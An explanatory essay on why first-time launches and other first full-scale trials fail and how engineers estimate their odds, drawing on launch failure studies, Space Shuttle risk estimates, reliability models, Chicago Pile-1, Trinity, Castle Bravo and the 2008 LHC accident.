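The evidence that process errors cause more failures than design errors is weaker than the percentages suggest. They correspond to about 25 process failures and 18 design failures, and if the two were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The design category also includes both ordinary mistakes and unforeseen phenomena. Even if unforeseen phenomena caused every design failure and every unexplained failure, they would account for less than half of all failures, and the true share is probably much lower.

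A failure can also start in one system and appear in another. Propulsion problems showed up in 46% of the failures, but only ten of the 23 that appeared in an engine or motor had started there. Nine began in the tanks and pipes that supply propellant, three in the electronics or software, and one in the guidance system. A study that classified failures only by the part that visibly broke would wrongly count many of these as engine faults.

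In *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2019) examined the root causes of 54 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems. They attributed 87% of the root causes to people and less than 9% to hardware. Gaps in testing and systems engineering, together with engineering and process errors, made up 63%. Most failures had several root causes, so these percentages are shares of causes, not of failures. The study included eight failures from development flights, which they found very similar to failures of rockets already in service. This similarity is some reason to apply the results to first attempts, but eight cases are few, and four of them were N1 launches.

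*Spacecraft Failure Analysis from the Perspective of Design Decision-Making* (Kattakuri and Panchal, 2019) examined ten launch failures from 2009 to 2015. In one, a technician installed sensors upside down on a Russian Proton rocket. In another, workers using outdated instructions loaded about 1.6 tonnes too much liquid oxygen. By the rule above, six of the ten were fairly clear process errors, and none clearly involved an effect unknown to the field. The other four are harder to classify because the investigators' findings left too much unresolved.

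Other studies give less information about how common each cause is. Newman (2001), in *Failure-space*, reviewed 50 failures and found recurrent problems in design, manufacturing and the testing of both, but the abstract doesn't give the share of failures due to each. Tafazoli (2007), in *A Study of On-Orbit Spacecraft Failures*, covered 156 failures on 129 spacecraft over 25 years, about 41% of them in the spacecraft's first year, and recommended adequate testing, backups and flexibility. Lao (2024) counted 1,174 faults in the power systems of orbiting spacecraft and found that solar arrays accounted for the most. These counts show which equipment had the most faults, but not whether the builders could have foreseen them.

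### Why inquiries tend to find process errors

A missed check is easier to recognise once investigators know how a mission failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that the project's reviews had dealt with thousands of potential problems, and it considered the reasons for leaving the real units out of the simulations technically valid. The board only had to identify one test that would have revealed the fault, which is easier than deciding in advance which of many possible tests are worth running, as the engineers had to do.

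The studies also sample failures almost exclusively, so they cannot show how often the same mistakes do no harm. The Aerospace Corporation recounts that after one failure of an American upper stage called the IUS, engineers reviewed data from earlier flights and found that a connector had jammed every time. Seven of those flights had escaped failure only because the parts were jerked loose at the last moment. To measure how much skipping a test raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how many successful missions skipped it.

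Some methods of classifying failures make a finding of process error likely from the start. Go and colleagues sorted failures by whether investigators mainly recommended changing a procedure or a design. They note that process errors may be common in their results simply because procedures are easier to change. Williams and colleagues quote NASA's definition of a root cause, which requires it to be "an organizational factor". Under that definition, a failure to look for an unknown physical effect can be a root cause, but the effect itself cannot. Williams and colleagues identified root causes by working out what action would have prevented each failure and treating its absence as the cause, but such an action can be found for almost any failure, at least in hindsight.

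NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory was lost in 2009 because the nose cone of its Taurus XL rocket did not separate, and investigators could not determine why. Kattakuri and Panchal nevertheless list poor quality control and inspection as contributing factors, which the evidence from that failure did not justify. They may still be right, because another Taurus XL failed in the same way two years later and investigators then found poorly controlled manufacturing.

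According to Williams and colleagues, Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies software and accidents, considers the distinction between root and immediate causes artificial and thinks it can keep investigators from finding the true causes. Investigators using her method, STAMP, look for safety constraints that nobody enforced, from the software up to management and government. One of her cases is a 1999 Titan IV launch that left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a zero instead of a one in the flight software. Her analysis of that error alone took 30 pages to summarise. Her objection also applies to the rule used above, because that rule gives each loss a single label.

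Missing data probably adds to the bias. A process error leaves evidence on the ground, in software, specifications and assembly records, so investigators can find it even if the spacecraft is lost. Evidence of an unforeseen physical effect may exist only aboard the spacecraft. SpaceX had debris and more than 3,000 channels of video and measurements. If the same vessel had burst on a distant probe that was not transmitting, investigators might never have considered frozen oxygen as a cause.

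When data is scarce, engineers also tend to attribute failures to causes they have seen before. NASA's STEREO mission lost a motion sensor in 2007 to a contaminated connector. Another failed in October 2014, and NASA engineers had so little data that they could say only that the problem might have been similar. Even for a well-studied failure, different accounts can give different causes. Williams and colleagues list pogo as the problem on the last N1 flight, but Boris Chertok's evidence points to an exploding oxygen pump.

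### Two opposite lessons

If most failures come from mistakes in applying existing knowledge, care and checking might be enough to prevent them. NASA's Mars programme offers some support for this. After its losses in 1999, the programme returned to more conservative management with much more money, according to NASA (2013). All six landers NASA has sent to Mars since then have succeeded. Weather-related launch failures almost stopped after 1996, which Go and colleagues attribute to better forecasts and stricter launch rules. Comprehensive testing is similarly essential for Moon landers, according to jatan.space.

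A complex system can fail even when its engineers fully understand the physics, because people still have to apply that knowledge correctly thousands of times. If a rocket depends on 10,000 steps, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal mistake that nobody notices, almost one rocket in ten would fail, although each mistake would look easily avoidable afterwards. In the American launches, process and design errors continued at a fairly constant rate for 35 years. Engineers kept modifying their rockets and may have introduced new faults as fast as they removed old ones.

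Checking reduces the number of mistakes, but each check takes time and money and can itself contain errors. Many builders now want to check less. *An Analysis of Ground Test and On-Orbit Failures of American Spacecraft* (Tullino and Keys, 2023) describes a growing willingness to accept more failures in return for cheaper spacecraft and faster launches, and looks for a compromise.

Checking also works best against faults that somebody has thought of. The Ariane 5 board wanted engineers to assume that software was faulty until shown otherwise, and to test as much real equipment as possible under realistic conditions. A realistic test can expose a fault that nobody had anticipated, as the Firefly explosion did before the stage could fly.

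SpaceX never established exactly how the oxygen in its helium vessel ignited, but it made the rocket safer by loading warmer helium and returning to a procedure based on more than 700 successful loadings. It later redesigned the vessels, and according to SpaceNews, Musk said the new ones could withstand more than twice their working pressure. Builders of a wholly new system can also add strength, but they have no proven procedure to return to.

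## How to estimate the odds for a system that has never flown

A new rocket has no flight record from which to calculate its failure rate, but regulators, customers and crews want to know the odds before the first launch. Engineers can estimate the odds from the reliability of the rocket's parts, or they can start from the record of similar rockets and adjust it as tests and flights reveal faults. Both approaches have produced badly wrong estimates, most of them too optimistic.

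### Multiplying the parts

The simplest calculation treats a mission as a chain of steps that must all work. If the steps are independent, so that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely, the chance of success R is the product of the chances for each step:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If all n steps have the same reliability r, the chance that they all work is R = rⁿ. The Webb telescope had 344 single points of failure. If each of those items had a 99.9% chance of working, the telescope had a 71% chance of success. At 99.99% per item the chance is 97%, and at 99% it is 3%.

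The answer therefore depends on differences in reliability that are almost impossible to measure. For Webb to have a 99% chance of success, each step could fail only about once in 34,000 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test every step about 100,000 times without a failure. In practice they have to use judgement, and nobody can tell from experience whether a latch is 99.9% or 99.99% reliable.

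Steps are also rarely independent. Without backups, shared causes of failure make the product too low. In the extreme case, where the 344 steps either all work or all fail together, 99.9% per step gives 99.9% for the mission instead of 71%. With backups, assuming independence makes the estimate too high. Suppose two computers each fail once in 100 flights. If their failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 10,000. If a tenth of each computer's failures come from a fault that stops both, both fail about once in 900 flights. A shared software fault of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5.

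Leaving out a step always makes the estimate too high. If engineers calculate 97% but forget one step with a 90% chance of working, the true figure is about 87%. A list of parts can also miss faults in how the parts interact, like the one that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander.

Calculations of this kind can also be too pessimistic. An early NASA analysis gave Apollo less than a 5% chance of success, yet six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so and returned. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do irreparable harm, and the agency stopped producing them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, a bad early experience strengthened NASA's preference for relying on careful design instead of risk calculations.

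### Fault trees and the Space Shuttle

A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the events that could cause it. If any one of several independent events would be enough, the probability of the accident is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is close to the sum p₁ + p₂ + … when the probabilities are small. If several of these events must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities. For example, a spacecraft might be lost if its engine explodes (1 in 500) or if both of its computers fail (1 in 10,000). The total risk is about 1 in 476, and nearly all of it comes from the engine, so a third computer would add too little safety to justify its cost. A full study of this kind, covering equipment, human error and outside hazards, is called a probabilistic risk assessment.

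The Space Shuttle is a good test of such estimates because people estimated its risk both before and after its accidents. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. He wrote in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

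A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the count covered uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

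Accounts differ on what managers believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA figure of 1 in 10,000 from before the accident. NASA's inspector general says that managers thought the risk was 1 in 100, according to Space.com's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*

The table shows more formal estimates. The 1 in 78 figure is from the Los Angeles Times, and the others are from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

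| Date | Basis | Chance of losing a Shuttle or its crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Judgement combined with failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| Soon after Challenger | Contractor's study | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | Risk assessment of some systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

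NASA lost two crews in 135 Shuttle flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. The full assessments come close to this rate, but engineers made them after both accidents and could take the accidents into account.

NASA engineers later used the full model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites their results as 1 in 12 for the first launch and 1 in 90 for one of the last. Compared with 1 in 12, the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was about 8,000 times too low, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about eight times too low.

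The hindsight risk estimates may be too high, however. collectSPACE reported a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. At those odds, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without losing a crew. NASA may have been lucky, but analysts may also overestimate the probability of an accident they know happened. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22%, so the Challenger accident was consistent with their estimate. At the managers' estimate, the chance was 1 in 4,000.

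Fault trees leave out risks too. NASA added software errors to its Shuttle risk assessment partly because of an analysis by Orr, who worked on the flight software. Software errors were the seventh-largest risk on the first flight, at about 1 in 600. In September 1981, all four main computers froze while a crew practised an emergency landing in a simulator. The fault could occur only if engines failed in quick succession, but Columbia had already flown with it in April.

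Benjamin and colleagues point out a more general weakness. Fault trees work well for tracing failures through the connections engineers designed, but both Shuttle accidents spread through connections nobody intended. Hot gas leaked past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters and reached the fuel tank. In 2003, foam from Columbia's fuel tank broke a hole in its wing. Engineers knew that seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers.

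### Rates from similar systems

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating a success rate from a short record. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no attempts the answer is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after one success and falls to 1/3 after one failure.

The rule follows from assuming that, before any attempts, every underlying success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This starting assumption, called a prior, is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to having already seen a successes and b failures, so the general formula is (s + a)/(n + a + b). The half success and half failure in the FAA's worked example correspond to Beta(½, ½).

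The prior usually matters less than the reference class. Since 2010, new builders have succeeded on 5 of 18 debuts and experienced builders on 24 of 33. Laplace's rule gives the next new builder a 30% chance of success and the next experienced one 71%. The FAA's prior gives 29% and 72%.

Laplace's rule does badly on second flights. The observed rates below come from Slingshot's table of launches since 2010.

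| First flight | Laplace's prediction for the second | Second flights that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 67% | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Failure | 33% | 8 of 13 (62%) |

The gap after a failure is only partly due to builders giving up. If the five rockets that had no second flight had flown again and failed, the second-flight success rate would still have been 44%.

A different prior cannot solve the problem, because Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one flight to the next. If it did, second flights would on average succeed as often as first flights, about 55% of the time. If 85% of the rockets with a successful debut then succeeded again, only about 18% of the others could succeed on their second flight. The real figure is more than three times as high because builders find out what failed and fix it.

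American regulators also start from the records of similar systems. Under the federal launch rule 14 CFR 450.131, an operator whose rocket has flown fewer than twice must take account of earlier flights by similar vehicles. After two flights, the operator must use the rocket's own record, including anomalies, "in a statistically valid manner", according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile.

The FAA's draft guidance lets operators give each similar flight a weight between 0 and 1, so ten flights with a weight of 0.5 would count as five. Operators can also use a different set of vehicles for each phase of flight. For a winged spacecraft, capsules may be a good guide to the hottest part of re-entry but not to the glide that follows. The FAA lets operators use estimates built up from the reliability of individual parts, but only if the results agree with flight history. It warns that until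 a design is very mature, a rocket's real reliability is typically far below its builder's target.

Counting only successes and failures also ignores near misses. Before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on several flights, but officials took the crews' safe return as evidence that the seals were safe. On one flight, a seal eroded to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, and officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. Because the design did not allow for any crack, he argued, there was no safety factor.

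The FAA lets operators count such warnings as partial failures. Suppose a fuel leak destroys a booster after it lands safely, but could have destroyed it during two earlier engine burns. The operator may score each of those burns as half a success and half a failure.

### Models of reliability growth

Reliability-growth models try to predict how quickly repairs will reduce the failure rate. In 1964 an engineer named Duane published data on electrical and aircraft equipment whose average failure rate had fallen steadily with use. If N is the number of failures up to time t, his formula is

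N/t = Kt^(−α)

K sets the starting level, and α measures how quickly the equipment improves. An α of zero means no improvement.

Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this pattern into a statistical model. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures is λt^β and the current failure rate is λβt^(β−1), where β equals 1 − α and λ corresponds to K. The model lets engineers calculate an uncertainty range as well as a single estimate.

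The Shuttle's main engines, for example, had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, according to Feynman's figures, with 13 failures in the first half and three in the second. An engine runs for 500 seconds per mission, so the average rate is about one failure in 31 missions if improvement is ignored. The fall from 13 to three implies a β of about 0.3, which makes the current rate about 1 in 104. The model predicts nearly four failures in the next 250,000 seconds. Feynman guessed at least one, which is a rate of at least 1 in 500 missions.

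Other estimates of the chance of engine failure were 1 or 2 in 100 by an independent engineer, 1 in 300 by engineers at Marshall, 1 in 10,000 by engineers at the manufacturer Rocketdyne, and 1 in 100,000 by NASA management. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a serious failure on a test stand would not always destroy a Shuttle. No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, which fits both Marshall's estimate and Rocketdyne's.

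Defect-elimination models describe the repairs more directly. Suppose a rocket has several hidden defects, and defect i causes a failure with probability qᵢ on each flight until engineers find and remove it. The chance that it is still there after n flights is (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that the next flight fails is

1 − [1 − q₁(1 − q₁)ⁿ] × [1 − q₂(1 − q₂)ⁿ] × …

Suppose a rocket has one bad defect that causes failure on a third of flights and ten rare defects that each cause failure on 1%. Its first flight has a 40% chance of failing. After five flights, the risk falls to about 13% because engineers have probably found the bad defect. After 50 flights, it is still about 6% because most of the rare defects remain.

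This model has the opposite weakness to Laplace's rule. If all new rockets had the same defects, those that failed on their debut would do better on their second flight than those that succeeded, because only the failures would have led to repairs. In fact they do worse, succeeding 62% of the time on their second flight, compared with 85% for rockets whose debut succeeded. A good forecast has to account for both the repairs that follow a failed debut and the fact that a successful debut suggests a better rocket.

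Reliability does not automatically improve with flight experience either. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps and hardly changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the risk fell by about 40% after Challenger. Later, a ban on Freon forced NASA to change how it applied foam to the fuel tank, which raised the risk by about 80%.

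Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless fitted smooth curves to the Shuttle and three families of rockets, and found that the risk of loss halved about every 40 flights. That is much slower than the improvement in Slingshot's table, where the failure rate falls from 45% on the first flight to 27% on the second. The difference is partly because bad rockets drop out of Slingshot's data. For the older rockets, Benjamin and colleagues also averaged over enough flights to include ten failures, which hides any rapid improvement at the start.

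If a rocket has never flown, the starting value for a growth model has to come from something other than its own flights. Ground tests can provide one, but only for faults that the tests can reveal. Data from similar rockets can also provide one, and the Aerospace Corporation uses such data in its forecasts.

### An allowance for unknown risks

Engineers routinely add a reserve to their estimates of a spacecraft's cost and weight, but NASA did not traditionally require one for the probability of an accident. Benjamin and colleagues, in a paper funded by NASA, propose multiplying the known risk:

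total risk = known risk × (1 + m)

Here m stands for risks that nobody has thought of or that engineers have underestimated. The suggested values depend on the technology and how the project is run.

| Conditions | Suggested m |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | 0 |
| New system with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | About 1 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first | About 2 |
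| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| New technology and extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 |

If m is 4, a project would have to bring the risk calculated in its assessment below 1 in 500 to keep its total risk below 1 in 100.

The values come from comparing total risk with known risk in past programmes. Just before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle's risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. The ratio was about three for early Atlas rockets and ten for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family. Nuclear power plants had core meltdowns at four to ten times the rate the first major study predicted. Careful assessments of new systems have therefore tended to underestimate risk by a factor of about three to ten. Estimates based mainly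 on confidence, such as the 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle, have been too low by a much larger factor, so a multiplier of this size would not correct them.

The evidence for each row of the table is thin because most of the values come from one or two programmes. The value for familiar technology is based on the Delta rocket. The same paper estimates that rocket's unknown risks at close to zero, so an m of 1 is cautious there. No formula can show that the next system will have as many unknown risks as the last one.

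Scaling unknown risk in proportion to known risk is also debatable. Benjamin and colleagues argue that good safety measures often reduce both. After Columbia, for example, crews inspected the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from tiny meteoroids. But if a team's estimate of known risk is low because it overlooked a danger, multiplication also lowers the allowance for unknown risk, which ought to be larger. The guidelines try to avoid this by requiring a full risk assessment first.

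Before Orion's uncrewed flight in 2022, NASA put the chance of losing the capsule at 1 in 125 (Wattles, 2026, *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward*). An m of 4 would have made this 1 in 25. Orion came back, but with heat shield damage that engineers had not expected.

### What a probability means for a single flight

For an airliner that flies thousands of times, a failure probability of 1 in 100 means about one failure in every 100 flights. A system that will be used only once has no such long-run rate, but the probability can still describe how confident the evidence entitles someone to be. Two engineers with different information can therefore give different numbers for the same rocket without either having made a mistake. People can check a forecaster's reliability across many forecasts, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time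 in ten.

A failure on a single flight is much stronger evidence about the risk than a success. Suppose one engineer puts the risk of failure at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. A failure would almost settle the argument, because it is 10,000 times as likely if the first engineer is right. A success is only about 1.1 times as likely if the second is right, so it would leave the disagreement nearly unchanged.

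The best number to use for a given rocket can also depend on the decision. The FAA describes a rocket whose failures are equally likely in its first and second stages, with an uncertainty of ten percentage points. For launches from California, where first-stage failures endanger more people, the operator should cautiously assume that 60% of failures happen in the first stage. For launches from Florida, where second-stage failures endanger more people, it should assume 40%.

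NASA refused to publish a risk estimate for Artemis II before its launch in April 2026. John Honeycutt, who led the mission management team, said of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality", Wattles reported. But he said the chance of the mission not going as planned was probably worse than 1 in 50 and better than the 1 in 2 for a new rocket's first flight. Honeycutt was right that one earlier flight could not support a precise number. NASA still had to decide whether the risk to the crew was acceptable, though, and even a wide range is more useful for that decision than no estimate.

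## First full-scale trials outside spaceflight

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 had no earlier reactors from which to estimate their odds of success. They relied on theory, experiments with smaller piles, and measurements they took as the reactor grew. Engineers and physicists have faced similar first trials with bombs, airliners and particle accelerators.

### Chicago Pile-1

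When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reproduction factor, k, is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. Physicists call a reactor critical when k is 1.

Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built its pile in layers from graphite bricks and lumps of uranium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each layer raised the neutron multiplication factor, k. The team had already tested the theory on smaller piles that could not become critical. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) reports 30 of them.

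Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) describes how the team tracked the pile's approach to the critical point. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity. In theory, the activity would become infinite at the critical point, so the ratio would fall to zero. The values in the last column of the table below come from extending a straight line through each measurement and the one in the row above.

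| Layers built | Fermi's ratio | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 229 | – |
| 36 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 9.5 | 56 |

The pile became critical at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th. At first, the simple forecasts predicted criticality too early, which was the safe direction for an error.

The original design was less accurate. The team had planned a full sphere and had hung a balloon-cloth bag around the pile so they could pump out the air if it needed help to become critical. It needed neither the full sphere nor the pumping. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. That error was several times the 0.0006 by which k exceeded 1 in the finished pile, so the team could not have known exactly where to stop without measuring as they built.

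Fermi's team had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before the pile reached the layer at which it could become critical. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile below critical. On 2 December 1942 they removed all but one, and George Weil pulled that one out in steps. After each of the early steps, Fermi correctly predicted where the neutron count would level off. Shortly before lunch a safety rod dropped in automatically because somebody had set its limit too low. In the afternoon the count kept rising without leveling off.

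With all the cadmium out, the reaction doubled only about once a minute, because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. The team also had a weighted rod that a man could release by cutting a rope with an axe, and three men ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Allardice and Trapnell, who drew on participants' memories, write that Fermi ordered the shutdown after 28 minutes. Fermi himself reported that the automatic safety rods stopped the reaction, and his report is probably more reliable because he wrote it soon afterwards.

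The pile stood on a university campus in a large city. The Nuclear Museum says the project chose the site after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely. He had good reasons to think so, but the people living nearby had no say in the decision.

### First flights of airliners

Aircraft makers also increase risk gradually in testing. Boeing and Airbus have designed 15 families of jet airliner, from the 707 to the A350, and none crashed on its first flight. With only 15 cases, the true risk of a first-flight crash could be as high as about 15%, but the record is far better than that of new rockets.

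Before a first flight, engineers test models in wind tunnels, run the control systems on a ground rig, and bend the wings of a complete airframe that will never fly. In 2009 such a test showed too much strain where the Boeing 787's wings met its body, and Boeing postponed the first flight by nearly six months. Pilots also drive a new aircraft along the runway at increasing speeds before its first takeoff. They stay close to an airport on the first flight and can land if something seems wrong. The crew of the first Boeing 747 cut their flight short in February 1969 because of a problem with a flap.

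First flights succeed so often partly because pilots leave the harder conditions for later. In October 1963, two months after its first flight, the prototype of the British BAC One-Eleven entered a stall during a test and could not recover, and all seven people aboard died. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, first flew without trouble in 1949, but two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked their metal cabins. The Boeing 737 MAX first flew in 2016. Faulty sensor readings and badly designed control software together caused two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The Comet's test pilots could not have discovered metal fatigue in a few hours of flying, and the 737 MAX's software became dangerous only when a sensor failed.

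### Trinity and the bomb used without a full test

On 16 July 1945 American physicists tested the first atomic bomb, at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Explosives had to compress the bomb's plutonium very evenly. The physicists could not build up to a nuclear explosion in small steps, but they had practised the compression with metals that could not sustain a chain reaction, and in May they had set off about 100 tons of TNT to check their instruments.

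The scientists behind the 1945 Trinity test were fairly confident that the bomb could work, but not about how powerful it would be. In an informal betting pool, their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual figure was about 20,000 tons. The project had built a huge steel vessel to save the plutonium if the bomb failed, but decided not to use it. A failure would have wasted scarce plutonium and time, but probably killed no one.

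Three weeks later, the United States dropped a simpler, gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested a complete one. Physicists had tested its mechanism without a nuclear explosion and had measured how the uranium behaved near the critical point. They also had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The bomb killed tens of thousands of people, and it counts as a success only in the sense that the design worked as they had calculated.

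### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The worst outcome physicists considered for the Trinity test was that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his colleague Arthur Compton. Oppenheimer also asked about hydrogen in the oceans, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

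If the Trinity bomb had been able to ignite the atmosphere, as some feared, the test would have been a first critical try, because nobody would have survived to make another. A smaller test could not show whether ignition was possible, and no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely.

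Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the fullest version of the argument in 1946, after Trinity. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it was above 1, the fire would die out.

Since they had no measurements, they assumed nitrogen fused about as readily as the size of its nuclei allowed, which exaggerated the danger. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature they considered. The safety factor was about 1.6 at its lowest, according to the summary quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

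The safety margin against killing everyone on Earth was that thin only at more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke note that bombs heat the air to just a few million. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed.

Pessimistic assumptions about known reactions do not protect against a reaction that the physicists left out. Teller and his colleagues acknowledged that some other kind of burning was remotely possible, and asked for further work because their argument was complicated and lacked experimental support. Bethe (2020), in an article republished after his death, offered a check that depended less on listing every reaction. The centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees, much hotter than the material around a bomb, so nuclear reactions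 should be more frequent there. Yet stars burn for millions or billions of years without exploding.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, nearly nine years after the Trinity test, American bomb designers tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected the equivalent of five or six million tons of TNT but got 15 million, because they had overlooked an important reaction.

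According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers underestimated how much the bomb's fuel, a compound containing two forms of lithium, would add to the explosion. In the usual account, they counted on one form and expected little from the other, lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact miscalculation remains classified. An earlier hydrogen device had exploded successfully in 1952, but it contained no lithium fuel, so it could not reveal the mistake.

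The planners were also wrong about where the radioactive debris would go. After the 1952 test, researchers had accounted for only about 5% of the debris, and some planners concluded that large explosions carried most of it into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was less dangerous. They widened their safety margins for Bravo, but based them on this mistaken assumption. Bravo exploded on a coral reef, and its fallout covered inhabited islands, including Rongelap, about 180 kilometres away.

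The United States evacuated 236 islanders, but people on two atolls waited two days or more. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the official danger area. One of them died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse. The designers, who had underestimated this bomb's energy, overestimated that of a later bomb in the same series, which produced far less than planned.

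### The 2008 collider accident

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, failed even though its engineers understood the physics and increased the power gradually. Its magnets form a ring 27 kilometres around, and liquid helium keeps them cold enough to carry very large currents without resistance. Beams first circulated on 10 September 2008. The machine failed nine days later, with no beam circulating, while engineers were testing the last of the ring's eight sections by raising its current. The other seven had already passed.

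A faulty joint between two magnets overheated. Within about a second an electric arc formed and pierced the container around the helium, which escaped and expanded. The pressure built up faster than the relief valves could release it and pushed heavy magnets off their supports. Nobody was hurt, but engineers had to remove 53 magnets for repair or replacement, and the collider did not restart for 14 months.

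The ring has about 10,000 such joints. Engineers knew how low their resistance had to be, so a process error caused the loss. After the accident, they also found unusual heating in temperature records from an earlier test at lower current, a warning sign that nobody had looked for before.

Some people had feared a much worse accident, in which the collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions with the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. Like Bethe with the stars, they could point to similar events that had already occurred in nature.

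### Theory and the ability to stop

The builders of Chicago Pile-1 and the airliners could calculate in advance what ought to happen, and they could stop when a measurement disagreed. Castle Bravo's designers also had detailed calculations, but they could not find out that these were wrong until the bomb exploded.

Being able to stop a trial helps only if a warning appears early enough and somebody notices it. Fermi's team had weeks of measurements and then a reaction that doubled once a minute, while the collider's engineers had about a second once the joint failed. A trial can also succeed without a way to stop it. Nobody could have halted Trinity after it was set off or called back the first Saturn V after launch, but both followed extensive tests of their parts, and the likely failures were tolerable.

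### Why there is no overall success rate

These cases cannot give a success rate, because nobody has compiled a list of all first full-scale trials outside spaceflight. Astronomers and insurers record nearly every rocket launch, including routine ones, but no one keeps a similar record of every new reactor, dam, chemical plant and accelerator. It is also unclear which of these were new enough to count.

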